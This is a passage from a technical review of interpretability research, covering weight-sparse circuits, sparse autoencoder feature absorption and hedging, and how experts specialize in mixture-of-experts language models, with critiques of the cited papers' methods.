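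At the same prediction loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary dense model. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, so the circuit's components were necessary as well as sufficient.

Some circuits were simple enough to describe completely. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one channel detects the quotation mark that opens a string, and another records its type. Later, an attention head (a component that copies information between tokens) uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to where the string must end.

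For nested lists, the model has to determine whether to close one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head applies a threshold to that average. Because a long list dilutes the average, Gao and colleagues predicted that the complete model would close too few brackets on long lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence that they had identified the real mechanism than the circuit's small size alone.

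Circuit size is a limited measure of roles, because a small circuit shows that a task needs few components but those components may also do other things. Gao and colleagues checked some of them on the whole training distribution and found that only some responded to a single concept. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several components that also had other functions. The three circuits they studied by hand were also the ones that looked simplest.

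### What sparse weights cost

The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce leading models. Zeroing more weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both, because each neuron then had fewer connections. Longer training generally made circuits larger even as it lowered the loss. Requiring too many activations to be zero worsened the trade-off between circuit size and prediction quality, so weight sparsity and activation sparsity aren't simply interchangeable.

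*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a web post about the method, treats the need to train a new model as a drawback of the method, not as its purpose. The post explains that researchers might accept this drawback because zeroing weights is the most direct way to ensure that components interact with only a few others.

To study existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. They edited the sparse model's activations to represent a single quotation mark instead of a double one, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test, on line endings in code, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two models store some information in corresponding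 ways, but two examples are too few to show that they divide labour the same way in general.

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the full model's computations. This can happen because the search can select any group of components that does the task, and the full network, with all its other components active, may do the task differently. Gao and colleagues themselves say that replacing activity with averages is an imperfect test.

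*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) treats the level of sparsity as one factor that can change the conclusions. It tests five sparsity levels with three random starts each, and its main comparison uses models with 75% of their weights at zero, whereas the sparsest OpenAI models have 99.9%. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* uses a language model to explain individual weights over the whole training distribution instead of on chosen tasks, since a component that looks simple on one task may do something else on other text.

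The results for sparse weights seem to conflict with a finding by Whittington and colleagues, who saw no separation of factors when they penalised weights in small networks. A likely reason is that every input to those networks was a dense mixture of all six factors, so a neuron needed many connections to isolate one. Code is split into separate tokens, many of which, such as an opening bracket, already mean something by themselves, so a neuron with only a few connections can pick them out. Sparse weights therefore give clear roles most easily when a few connections are enough to detect the concepts in the inputs.

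### Modules with few links between them

Researchers can also limit only the connections between groups of neurons. Suppose two modules each receive an image of one handwritten digit, and together they must determine whether the digits have the same parity (both odd or both even). If they can exchange only a single bit, the best solution is for each module to compute the parity of its own digit and send the result. With thousands of connections, one module could send its whole image to the other, and nothing would favour a clear division of labour.

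*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) found that dividing a small network into connected modules did not guarantee specialization. Modules could still take on overlapping work unless the separation between them was extreme. Specialization was more likely when the network had few resources, such as neurons or connections. It also required inputs with parts that could meaningfully be handled separately, and it changed over time as information passed between the modules.

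Experts within an MoE layer have no direct links to one another, so by this standard they are extremely separate. But the modules in these experiments received different inputs from the start, whereas experts receive whatever the router sends them. Limiting communication helps only if the parts also receive different information.

### Sparse autoencoders

The penalties so far act on a network while it learns its task. Researchers also apply sparsity after training, to describe a finished network. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations from one point in a model, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and rewrites it as a sum of a few items from a much larger dictionary:

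activation ≈ f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + f₃·d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is a direction in activation space, and fᵢ is the non-negative strength of that feature for the current token. A dictionary can have millions of features, but almost all of them have zero strength for any given token. Researchers hope that each direction represents one concept, even if each of the model's neurons responds to many.

Training minimises

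loss = |activation − reconstruction|² + λ·Σ fᵢ

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second is an L1 penalty on the strengths. Some versions instead fix the number of features that may be active. In either case, training changes only the dictionary, not the original model's weights. The sparsity penalty therefore affects the roles that researchers see when they look at the model through the dictionary, but it can't affect the roles of the model's own components.

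Zhou and Klindt give this approach some theoretical support. They consider a classifier that compresses many variables into fewer dimensions, with only a few variables active in any input. If no two sparse combinations of variables look the same after compression, anyone who knows the right directions can recover the variables exactly. Finding those directions is a separate problem, and the penalty can favour the wrong ones.

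### Why "starts with S" ignores "snake"

Suppose that a model's activations have two entries. The first is 1 for every word that starts with S, and the second is 1 only for "snake". The activation for "sun" is then (1, 0), and the activation for "snake" is (1, 1). An obvious dictionary would have one feature for each entry. But a dictionary whose second feature points along the diagonal, in the direction (0.71, 0.71), reconstructs both words just as well:

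| Dictionary | Features active on "sun" | Features active on "snake" | Reconstruction error | L1 penalty on "snake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | "starts with S" at 1 | "starts with S" at 1, "snake" at 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Absorbing | "starts with S" at 1 | "snake" at 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary has a lower penalty, so training pushes the model towards it. Its "snake" feature has absorbed the fact that the word starts with S, and the "starts with S" feature stays inactive for that word. The encoder can easily learn this exception by subtracting the second entry from the first, which gives 1 for "sun" and 0 for "snake". Absorption would also lower a penalty that counts active features, since one feature replaces two.

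This is possible because "snake" never occurs without "starts with S". The general feature looks clean because its strongest examples all start with S. The exceptions are hard to notice because a list of examples doesn't show which words are missing.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *A is for Absorption* and measured it in dictionaries for language models. They tested features for a word's first letter, because the correct answer is known for every word. They trained a simple classifier to find each letter's direction in the model's activations, and identified the dictionary features that matched it best. They then looked for words on which the classifier was right but the matching features did not activate, while another feature contributed the letter's direction instead. Absorption appeared across hundreds of dictionaries, and changing their size or sparsity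 did not eliminate it. The test covers only spelling, so it doesn't show how common absorption is among features that matter more to an auditor, such as deception, for which there are no known correct answers to check against.

### Nested dictionaries

One remedy is to train several nested dictionaries. In a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, the first few features must reconstruct the activations by themselves, and so must a series of larger groups, each containing the previous one, up to the full dictionary. General features tend to end up in the small groups because they are useful on the most tokens.

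Suppose the smallest group in the example contains only "starts with S". If that feature is inactive on "snake", the group reconstructs (1, 1) as (0, 0), a squared error of 2. If it is active, the reconstruction is (1, 0) and the error is 1. With λ = 0.1, absorption reduces the L1 penalty by about 0.06 but adds 1 to the group's error, so it now increases the total loss.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) tested this design in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Nested dictionaries had less absorption and kept concepts more distinct, but they reconstructed activations slightly less accurately. So changing the objective can change the roles of a dictionary's features even though the model it describes stays the same.

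However, the small groups can create a different kind of mixing. If nine words have the activation (1, 0) and one has (1, 1), the single direction that best reconstructs all ten leans about 6 degrees from (1, 0) towards "snake". The general feature then includes a little of a specific one, which is called hedging.

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derives hedging from the same cause as splitting, in which a general feature breaks into narrower ones. A dictionary has to reconstruct accurately with few active features, and blending features that often occur together helps it do this. Earlier work tied splitting to large dictionaries, but the theory predicts that both effects can also appear in small ones. The effects depend on how often two features occur together, not on whether they are correlated. Two independent features that each appear in half of all tokens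 have zero correlation, but they occur together in a quarter of tokens, which is often enough for blending to help.

Features in a dictionary blend because they occur together, whereas the dog and aeroplane features could share a neuron because they never did. Knowing that an objective rewards sparsity is therefore not enough to predict which roles will merge.

### Roles in the dictionary and roles in the model

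The model's activation on "snake" contains information about the word's first letter even when the dictionary's "starts with S" feature doesn't activate, so the gap is in that feature rather than in any component of the model.

The difference also matters for interventions. Setting the "starts with S" feature to zero changes nothing for "snake", because the feature was already zero. Setting the first entry of the activation itself to zero turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), and the model loses the information that the word starts with S. A researcher who tried only the first intervention could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use first letters when it processes this word.

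*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists absorption among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicate features, features that are never active, and features that differ between random starts. Comparing dictionaries from different random starts is a useful check. If two dictionaries describe the same activations but only one contains a feature, that feature depends at least partly on how the dictionary was trained. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both dictionaries may have the same bias. For example, the ordinary penalty favours absorbing "starts with S" into "snake" in any dictionary.

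Gao and colleagues also warn that circuits built from dictionary features may partly reflect the chosen description instead of the model's own mechanisms. Partly for this reason, they trained models with sparse weights, whose neurons and connections they could study directly. The roles found this way belong to the model itself, but few people would use such a model because it takes so much compute to run.

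A dictionary may not always be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues find that the neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do, and they use these neurons to trace the circuits behind particular behaviours. Using neurons avoids describing roles that exist only in the dictionary. Not every neuron is necessarily monosemantic, however, since a circuit can involve few neurons even if each of them also has other functions.

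## What experts do in released models

Routing is a form of sparsity because each token uses only a few of an MoE layer's experts. If the router sends an expert only certain kinds of text, the expert's neurons have fewer concepts to represent and less need to combine them. Sparser routing should then reduce superposition, even without a sparsity penalty.

### Superposition in a toy model

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this prediction in small autoencoders. Each input had 100 artificial features, most of them zero when the features were sparse. A dense network compressed them into 20 dimensions. The MoE networks divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. With four experts, each had 5 dimensions, and the router picked one expert per input.

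The measure of superposition was roughly the number of features represented per dimension. A value above 1 means that some features have to share directions. The value was highest in the dense network and fell towards 1 as the number of experts grew. Each expert has its own dimensions, so features in different experts don't interfere.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of sparser routing. The networks used 1 of 4, 2 of 10 and 5 of 20 experts, so the fraction of experts used stayed between 0.2 and 0.25 while the experts became smaller and more numerous. Further tests with two or three features did make routing sparser, by adding experts while the router always picked one. Superposition fell there too, but each added expert also added dimensions, which reduced the need for features to share them.

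The mixture-of-experts models had less superposition, but they reconstructed their inputs less accurately than the dense network at every level of feature sparsity, partly because they represented fewer features. The gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

Less superposition also doesn't guarantee monosemantic neurons. Two features whose directions are at right angles don't interfere, but if both directions lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to both features. Chaudhari and colleagues call features monosemantic when they don't interfere, even if they share neurons.

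The router's starting weights affected which features an expert represented cleanly. Experts that were each assigned a starting group of features cleanly represented only the most important ones in that group. In networks with ten experts, 46% of experts represented no feature cleanly after an ordinary random start, compared with 34% after an assigned start. The paper is inconsistent about whether the main comparison used a balancing loss, so it can't show how balancing affects superposition.

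### Probing experts and dense layers

Herbst and colleagues looked for a similar effect by applying their k-sparse probes to 12 released language models, six MoE and six dense. In the MoE models, a single neuron often predicted a concept almost as well as 64 neurons. Probes of the dense models usually needed more neurons, and the difference appeared for parts of speech, LaTeX, code and general text.

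OLMoE outscored OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family. Both have about 7 billion parameters, but OLMoE uses only about 1 billion for each token, so its advantage does not come from having more parameters. Scores were also higher in models with sparser routing. Mixtral scored above the dense models but below Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose routing is four times as sparse.

However, Herbst and colleagues reported the best expert in the best layer for each concept, and the sparser models had many more experts to pick from. They also tested each expert only on the tokens it received, which left fewer tokens per expert in the sparser models. The figures below follow from the sizes of the models and the 5,000 tokens collected per concept, a quarter of which were for testing:

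| Model | Routing sparsity | Candidates | Average test tokens per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 layers | 1,250 |
| Mixtral | 0.25 | 256 experts | 313 |
| OLMoE | 0.125 | 1,024 experts | 156 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.06 | 6,144 experts | 78 |

The best score is more likely to be inflated by chance when there are fewer test tokens or more candidates. If every candidate were really 80% accurate, with independent errors, the best of 32 dense layers would score about 82% on average, and the best of Qwen3's 6,144 experts about 95%. Selection alone could therefore produce a trend in the same direction as the published one, though this example does not measure the bias in the published scores, because real experts are neither equally good nor independent. Choosing the best candidate on a separate set of tokens would remove the bias, but the paper describes only a training set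 and a test set.

The router's filter can also raise scores by changing the balance of the tokens. Half of the 5,000 tokens had the concept, but the tokens that reach an expert may be far less balanced. If 90% of them have the concept, a classifier that always predicts "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on balanced data. It would get the same score with one neuron as with 64, a pattern that Herbst and colleagues interpret as a sign of a dedicated neuron. They don't mention rebalancing the tokens after the filter.

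The router's filtering can still make a neuron easier to interpret. If a neuron would respond to both closing brackets and German nouns, but the router never sends German text to its expert, the neuron responds only to brackets in practice. This clear role depends on both the neuron and the router, so it doesn't show that training made the neuron itself respond to fewer kinds of input. Researchers could test that by probing dense layers on similarly filtered tokens, with the same number of candidates to choose from.

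### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues also labelled whole experts, in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, and many of Qwen3's exceeded 0.9. One OLMoE expert completes chemical names after pieces such as "-amine", and another continues the rules of role-playing games. A Qwen3 expert responds to the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks, rather than being broad domain specialists or simple token processors.

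The explaining and scoring models were given passages from the 40 that most strongly activated each expert, drawn from 2 million tokens of text. An average OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of those tokens, so even a good label may not describe most of what the expert does. The top passages can also produce a misleading label. One expert was labelled as completing common abbreviations because "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 passages, but it also completed ordinary words such as "jungle" and parts of web addresses. The label scored only 0.46.

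For ten experts in each of three OLMoE layers, the researchers also tested the labels on newly written sentences. The router consistently selected the labelled expert on sentences written for it, when chance would select it about one time in eight, so the labels help predict when an expert will be active. Two other results are weaker evidence. The labelled expert was usually among the eight largest contributors in its layer to the word that its label predicted, but OLMoE activates only eight experts per token, so any active expert that favours the word ranks in the top eight. The expert was also inactive 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts, but an average OLMoE expert is inactive for 87.5% of tokens.

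Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, found narrow roles with a different method. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million features each. An active feature's strength is w·y + b, where y is the layer's output and w and b belong to the autoencoder. Since y is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, the strength splits exactly:

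strength = b + Σ gᵢ·(w·Eᵢ(x)), summing over the selected experts

If the positive terms are 3, 1 and 1, the first expert contributes 60% of the positive total. In layer 30, the largest contributor supplied 51% on average, although the largest router weight averaged only 23%. Over the whole test corpus, 62% of the layer's features had exactly one expert with a share of at least 20%, and another 23% had two.

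Zhuo and colleagues used a language model to describe these features. For an expert on Java programming, 87% of the sampled features fitted that theme, compared with 2% of features from other experts. Other experts specialised in web page design, geometry and arithmetic. But expert 72 combined algorithms with exercise and health, so an expert can have two narrow, unrelated roles. The method inherits the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders, including absorption.

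Neither method shows that an expert is irreplaceable. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed experts at single tokens and measured the change in prediction loss. Removing seven of the eight active experts from one layer of OLMoE raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average in the early and middle layers they tested, and by 0.431 in the last layer. An expert in an early layer can therefore have an accurate label even though the model predicts almost as well without it.

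### Routing follows hidden states

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick are more sceptical about human labels. The router computes dot products, so two tokens with similar hidden states must receive similar scores. For expert i, the scores of tokens with hidden states x and x′ differ by rᵢ·(x − x′), which can't exceed the length of rᵢ times the distance between the hidden states. Tokens with distant hidden states can also receive the same score, as (1, 0) and (1, 5) do when the router vector is (1, 0). Specialization therefore reflects how the whole model arranges its hidden states, and explaining it is at least as hard as explaining that arrangement.

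In one study, researchers compared solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems. They ran the solutions through three MoE models and, for each solution, identified the most-used experts that together handled 80% of the token assignments. They measured the overlap between two solutions as the number of these experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Solutions to the same problem by different writers overlapped by about 60%, so two equally large sets would share three quarters of their experts. Solutions to different problems by the same writer overlapped about as much, and two solutions to the same problem by the same writer overlapped more.

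So the writer affects expert use about as much as the problem does. But all the texts were mathematics, so this comparison can't show whether mathematics and law use different experts. In a separate test, the researchers found that a passage of mathematics and a passage of general web text tended to have less similar hidden states, and correspondingly less similar expert use, than two passages from the same source.

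Expert use can also change between a prompt and its answer. The model Ling-mini used nearly the same experts for paired prompts, such as requests to explain a concept in plain language and in mathematical language. As the model answered, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others.

In the deepest layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used the same experts. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick removed 20 of the 32 experts from each of the last two layers, prediction loss rose by less than 10% on prompts but substantially on answers. They suggest that these layers were already computing the start of the answer, which this model words in much the same way whatever the question. Consistent with this, expert use became less similar when the standard conversation format was removed, and an ERNIE model that doesn't write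 out its reasoning showed no comparable effect. An expert's role may therefore depend on the text the model is about to write, and someone who examined only prompts could wrongly conclude that the 20 experts were useless.

### Experts used in every domain

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that a small group of experts, which they call a standing committee, receives much of the router weight in every domain. They divided the questions of the MMLU benchmark into nine domains and looked for experts that ranked near the top in nearly all of them. In OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the committees had one to five experts per layer and received up to 70.5% of the total router weight.

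These figures come from the last token of each question unless otherwise noted in the paper. If every multiple-choice prompt ended with the same cue, such as "Answer:", the last token would be the same in law and biology, and similar routing would be weak evidence of how the model processes either subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages and again found small committees, but with mostly different members. Of the 14 layers reported for both kinds of text, the two committees shared no members in six and exactly one in the other eight. A few experts may therefore dominate on each kind of text without forming a permanent core.

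They also removed the committee from one layer at a time in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The share of MMLU questions the model answered correctly fell from 39% to 12%, 9% and 3% for the three layers highlighted, and it gave no answer to more than a third of the questions. In the worst case, only about 5% of the answers it did give were right, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The removal seems to have disrupted the way the model answers, not just its knowledge. They didn't compare this with removing other experts, so the test doesn't show that the committee is special.

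In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) found much less dependence on a shared core in Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters. They disabled up to 32 of its 128 routed experts, starting with those most shared across different kinds of text. Accuracy on a harder version of MMLU fell by only about 11 percentage points, with no sudden collapse. This counts against the idea that widely used experts are always indispensable, though the model's shared expert stayed on, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite may differ.

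Salomone and colleagues also tested whether groups of experts serve single domains. For each of six domains, they chose the 16 experts per layer that the router favoured most for that domain relative to other text. They set the test's criteria before removing any experts. A group passed only if removing it harmed its own domain more than removing 16 random experts did, and at least three times as much as it harmed any other domain in the comparison.

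Only the Arabic group clearly passed. Removing it raised the loss on Arabic by 1.80 and on English, the next most affected language, by 0.43. The Spanish group was borderline because removing it also harmed Arabic. Removing the mathematics group lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 16 points and on general reasoning by 11, although the group looked more selective when measured by the probability of the correct solution. The accuracy tests used only 25 mathematics problems and 80 general questions. Arabic may be easier to separate because its script and vocabulary are distinctive, whereas mathematics and general reasoning need some of the same operations.

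### How far the findings conflict

Experts can have narrow roles even when different texts use mostly the same experts. In the invented layer whose four experts closed brackets, continued numbers, completed words and followed conjunctions, a page of code and a page of law would both use all four experts, so the overlap would be 100% even though every expert had a clear role. Herbst and colleagues describe what an expert does when it contributes most, while Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compare which experts whole texts use, so both results can hold in the same model.

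A router that uses hidden states can still route by meaning, because hidden states contain information about meaning. If one direction separates closing brackets from other tokens, a router vector that points along it sends brackets to one expert. The geometric account explains how the router makes this choice, and the label "closing brackets" describes the result. The remaining disagreement is about how often a short label is adequate. Labels fit the passages an expert responds to most strongly, but nobody has shown that they predict most of its routing during a long answer.

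Domains can also be easier to see in neurons than in experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identified, in six models, the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most to each kind of text. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different domains and about 6% by chance. The neurons were concentrated in certain experts, but many experts contained important neurons for several domains. An expert can therefore be active on both medicine and code while different neurons in it contribute most to each. Counts of how often the router selects each expert for each domain, like those in the DeepSeek-V3 report and in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, can't show this.

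The findings do conflict over shared experts. If removing a standing committee harms a model far more than removing equally busy experts, its members have a general role that others can't fill. The result from Command A+ suggests they may instead be interchangeable. Researchers can't settle this from usage figures. Engmann and colleagues tested four such measures, including how often an expert is selected, in five layers of each of three models. None reliably predicted which active experts would do more harm if removed.

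### What finished models can't show about balancing

Wang, Xu and colleagues infer from the committees they found that balancing losses may work against a model's natural organization. But the three models developed these committees despite being trained with balancing, and routing can be concentrated at one position while the overall load stays even. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, each token uses 6 of 64 routed experts, so an equal share for one expert is 9.4% of all tokens. If prompts are 100 tokens long, an expert that processes the last token of every prompt gets only 1% of all tokens this way, so its total load could still be average.

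Comparisons between released models have a different problem. The contrast between gpt-oss-20b and Trinity-Mini in how their routers respond to shared directions has two possible causes, because the models differ in optimizer as well as balancing method:

| | Balancing loss | No balancing loss |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | – |
| Muon | – | Trinity-Mini, Moonlight |

Without a model in either empty cell, the comparison can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the optimizer, which may well matter. DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight share an architecture, but in the layer that Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick examined, the lengths of the hidden states ranged from about 25 to 35 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 12 to 14 in Moonlight. The researchers attribute this difference to the optimizer, though the two models also use different balancing methods. They acknowledge that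 rigorously testing how balancing affects the router's response to its input would require training new models.

The number of experts devoted to each subject also has more than one possible explanation. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, Zhuo and colleagues classed 28 of the 128 experts under computing and 20 under mathematics and reasoning. They suggest that subjects with more training text receive more experts. Balancing could produce this pattern, because a larger subject needs more experts if the load is to be spread equally. But a larger subject may also contain more distinct tasks, which could attract more experts without any balancing. Qwen's developers have not published the mixture of training text, so even the link between experts and text is a conjecture.

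Released models are also a selected group. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found no router that ignored its input entirely, but they point out that such models perform poorly and developers would be unlikely to release them. Surveys of released models therefore probably miss the worst effects of too much or too little balancing. Zhuo and colleagues propose using their method to compare balancing losses, which would require models that differ only in how their developers balanced them. No two of the released models compared here meet that condition.

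## Losses meant to make experts specialize

If balancing makes experts too alike, a loss that pushes them apart should improve the model. Researchers can test this by training one model with the extra loss and one without it, which makes it easier to test than claims about released models. But the losses they have tried reward geometric differences, such as right angles between experts' outputs, rather than specialization in concepts a person could name. A better score therefore doesn't show that the experts have clear roles, or even that specialization caused the improvement.

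### Pushing apart experts that share a token

Guo, Lu and colleagues argue in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025) that balancing can start a vicious circle. The balancing loss pushes the router to send some tokens to experts that don't suit them, so the experts learn from overlapping text and grow more alike. The choice between similar experts hardly affects the prediction loss, so the router gets little guidance from it and follows the balancing loss instead. The router then weights the experts more evenly, which mixes their text further. The problem should be worst in fine-tuning, when the text is often narrow, such as mathematics alone.

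Guo and colleagues add two losses to the balancing loss. The orthogonality loss compares the outputs of experts that process the same token:

orthogonality loss = Σ |projection of Eⱼ(x) onto Eₖ(x)|², summing over all tokens and all pairs of different selected experts

If two experts output (3, 0) and (1, 1), the projection of the first onto the second is (1.5, 1.5), with a squared length of 4.5. The projection of the second onto the first is (1, 0), with a squared length of 1. The loss is the sum of these squared lengths, 5.5. It would be zero if the outputs were at right angles. But shrinking both outputs to a tenth of their length also lowers the loss, to 0.055, without changing their directions.

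The variance loss rewards the router for giving an expert different weights on different tokens:

variance loss = −(1/N)·Σ (gᵢ − average gᵢ)², summing over all tokens and experts

Suppose two tokens use the same two experts. If all the weights are 0.5, the variance loss is zero. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 for one token and 0.1 and 0.9 for the other, the loss is −0.32. Each expert's average weight is still 0.5, so the balancing loss doesn't change, and the two objectives are compatible, at least in principle. The variance loss would be just as low if the two tokens swapped experts, so the prediction loss still has to determine which expert suits which token.

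### Large gains in fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues tested the losses on DeepSeek-MoE-16B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight. They fine-tuned each model separately for 11 benchmarks, with 6,000 examples per benchmark, and trained only small sets of extra weights in the routers and experts. They compared the results with four existing methods, including a balancing loss alone and bias balancing.

The new losses gave the best score in 29 of the 33 combinations of model and benchmark. Compared with a balancing loss alone, they raised scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 15.7 to 35.0 in one model, from 44.8 to 50.9 in another and from 82.3 to 87.6 in a third. The lead over the best existing method was smaller, at 3 to 5 points. The new losses did not make the load less even. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MaxVio, a measure of load imbalance, ended near 2.5 with the balancing loss, with or without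 the new losses, and at 6.1 with no auxiliary loss.

Some of the improvement over the original models may come from better-formatted answers. The tests cut answers off at 512 tokens. Raising the limit to 2,048 improved Moonlight's MMLU score by 11 points before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with the new losses improved it by 6 points under the short limit but only 2.5 under the long one. On HumanEval, a programming test, the gain shrank proportionally less, from 15 points to 11.5.

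The evidence that balancing was the original problem is mixed. Models fine-tuned with no auxiliary loss did better than models fine-tuned with only a balancing loss, which supports that view. But when Guo and colleagues kept both new losses and made the balancing loss ten times weaker, scores fell on all five benchmarks they reported, including from 35.6 to 30.7 on MMLU. If balancing were the main obstacle, weakening it should have raised scores.

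The results on mixed data don't fit the diagnosis either. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Moonlight on 18,000 examples of mathematics, science and code together. The lead over a balancing loss alone was larger than in the single-subject runs on all five benchmarks reported for both kinds of run (on MMLU, for example, 8.4 points instead of 4.5). Under the diagnosis it should have been smaller, because balancing should conflict least with specialization when the text is varied. But the mixed set was three times as large, which may account for some of the difference.

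### What the specialization scores measured

Guo and colleagues measured specialization by counting how many of each token's nearest neighbours, among the token representations, had gone to a different expert. The new losses reduced this overlap by up to 45%. Similar tokens therefore went to the same expert more often, but the measure doesn't show what those tokens had in common.

Their other main measure, routing variance, rose by more than 150%, which they interpret as more decisive routing. But the formula in their appendix averages each expert's probability over all tokens, then measures how far these averages are from equal. For the two tokens above, it gives zero whether the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.1. By that formula, a rise means the experts' average probabilities have become less equal, not that the router chooses more decisively.

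In the comparison most relevant to balancing, Guo and colleagues report figures that contradict their conclusion. They report that the model with only a balancing loss had a higher silhouette score than the model with no auxiliary loss, which would mean that its experts' tokens formed more distinct clusters. Yet they conclude that the model without the loss was more specialized. Either the figures or the conclusion must be reversed, so this comparison can't show whether balancing made the experts overlap.

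### The same losses in pretraining

Hu and colleagues tested Guo and colleagues' orthogonality and variance losses in pretraining, when experts' roles first form. They used models of three sizes, from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, in two designs, each with and without a z-loss. Adding the two losses raised perplexity in all 12 comparisons. Hu and colleagues suspect that the variance loss is the cause, since it can make a router too confident too early.

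In fine-tuning, Hu and colleagues found that the same losses did help, but much less than in the original experiments. Average scores over eight benchmarks rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points across three models. On DeepSeek-MoE-16B, the GSM8K score rose by 2.4 points, compared with 19.3 in the original experiments. The training setups differed, and Hu and colleagues were testing their own rival method, so they may not have found the best settings for these losses. Still, the benefit depends on the stage of training.

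Their own method also uses two losses. The within-layer loss takes each pair of experts that process the same token and penalises the squared cosine similarity between their neurons' activations. Cosine similarity ignores length, so shrinking the activations doesn't reduce the loss. The loss targets activations because of how they affect gradients. For a single token, the gradient for an expert's output weights combines the expert's activations with an error signal that has the same direction for every selected expert. The gradients of two experts are therefore exactly as similar in direction as their activations. If the activations are at right angles, the token changes the two experts' output weights in unrelated directions.

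But the loss can be zero for two experts that compute the same function. The order of the neurons inside an expert is arbitrary, so neuron 1 in one expert need not correspond to neuron 1 in another. Suppose expert 2 is a copy of expert 1 with its two neurons in reverse order. If a token gives expert 1 the activations (1, 0), it gives expert 2 the activations (0, 1). These are at right angles, yet the two outputs are identical. Training may not produce such copies, but a low loss does not prove that the experts compute different functions.

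The cross-layer loss is supposed to make tokens follow consistent paths, such as expert 3 in one layer and then expert 5 in the next. For each token, it multiplies the probability of every expert in one layer by the probability of each of the k most likely experts in the next, and rewards a large sum of these products. Suppose k is 1, the first layer's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the next layer's are 0.7 and 0.3. The sum is 0.6·0.7 + 0.4·0.7 = 0.7, the highest probability in the next layer. For any k, the sum equals the total of the next layer's k highest probabilities, because the first layer's probabilities add up to 1. As published, the formula therefore rewards confident routing in every layer after the first, but does not reward any particular path.

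### A stability term that helped as much

Both of Hu and colleagues' losses lowered perplexity in pretraining. The figures below are for models with 1.1 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens. The second design has a shared expert and uses bias balancing:

| Losses added to balancing | Ordinary MoE | With a shared expert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.50 | 12.33 |
| Orthogonality and variance | 12.71 | 12.51 |
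| Within-layer | 12.44 | 12.29 |
| Cross-layer | 12.33 | 12.22 |
| Within-layer and cross-layer | 12.27 | 12.16 |
| z-loss | 12.33 | 12.07 |
| z-loss, within-layer and cross-layer | 12.17 | 11.99 |

The standard deviation across three random seeds was at most 0.02, so the gains from using both losses are unlikely to be due to chance. But they are poor evidence that specialization caused the improvement. In the ordinary model, the z-loss, a stability term, lowered perplexity as much as the cross-layer loss did. In the model with a shared expert, it helped more than both specialization losses together. It did so even though its gradient tends to weaken the router's preferences, which the cross-layer loss strengthens.

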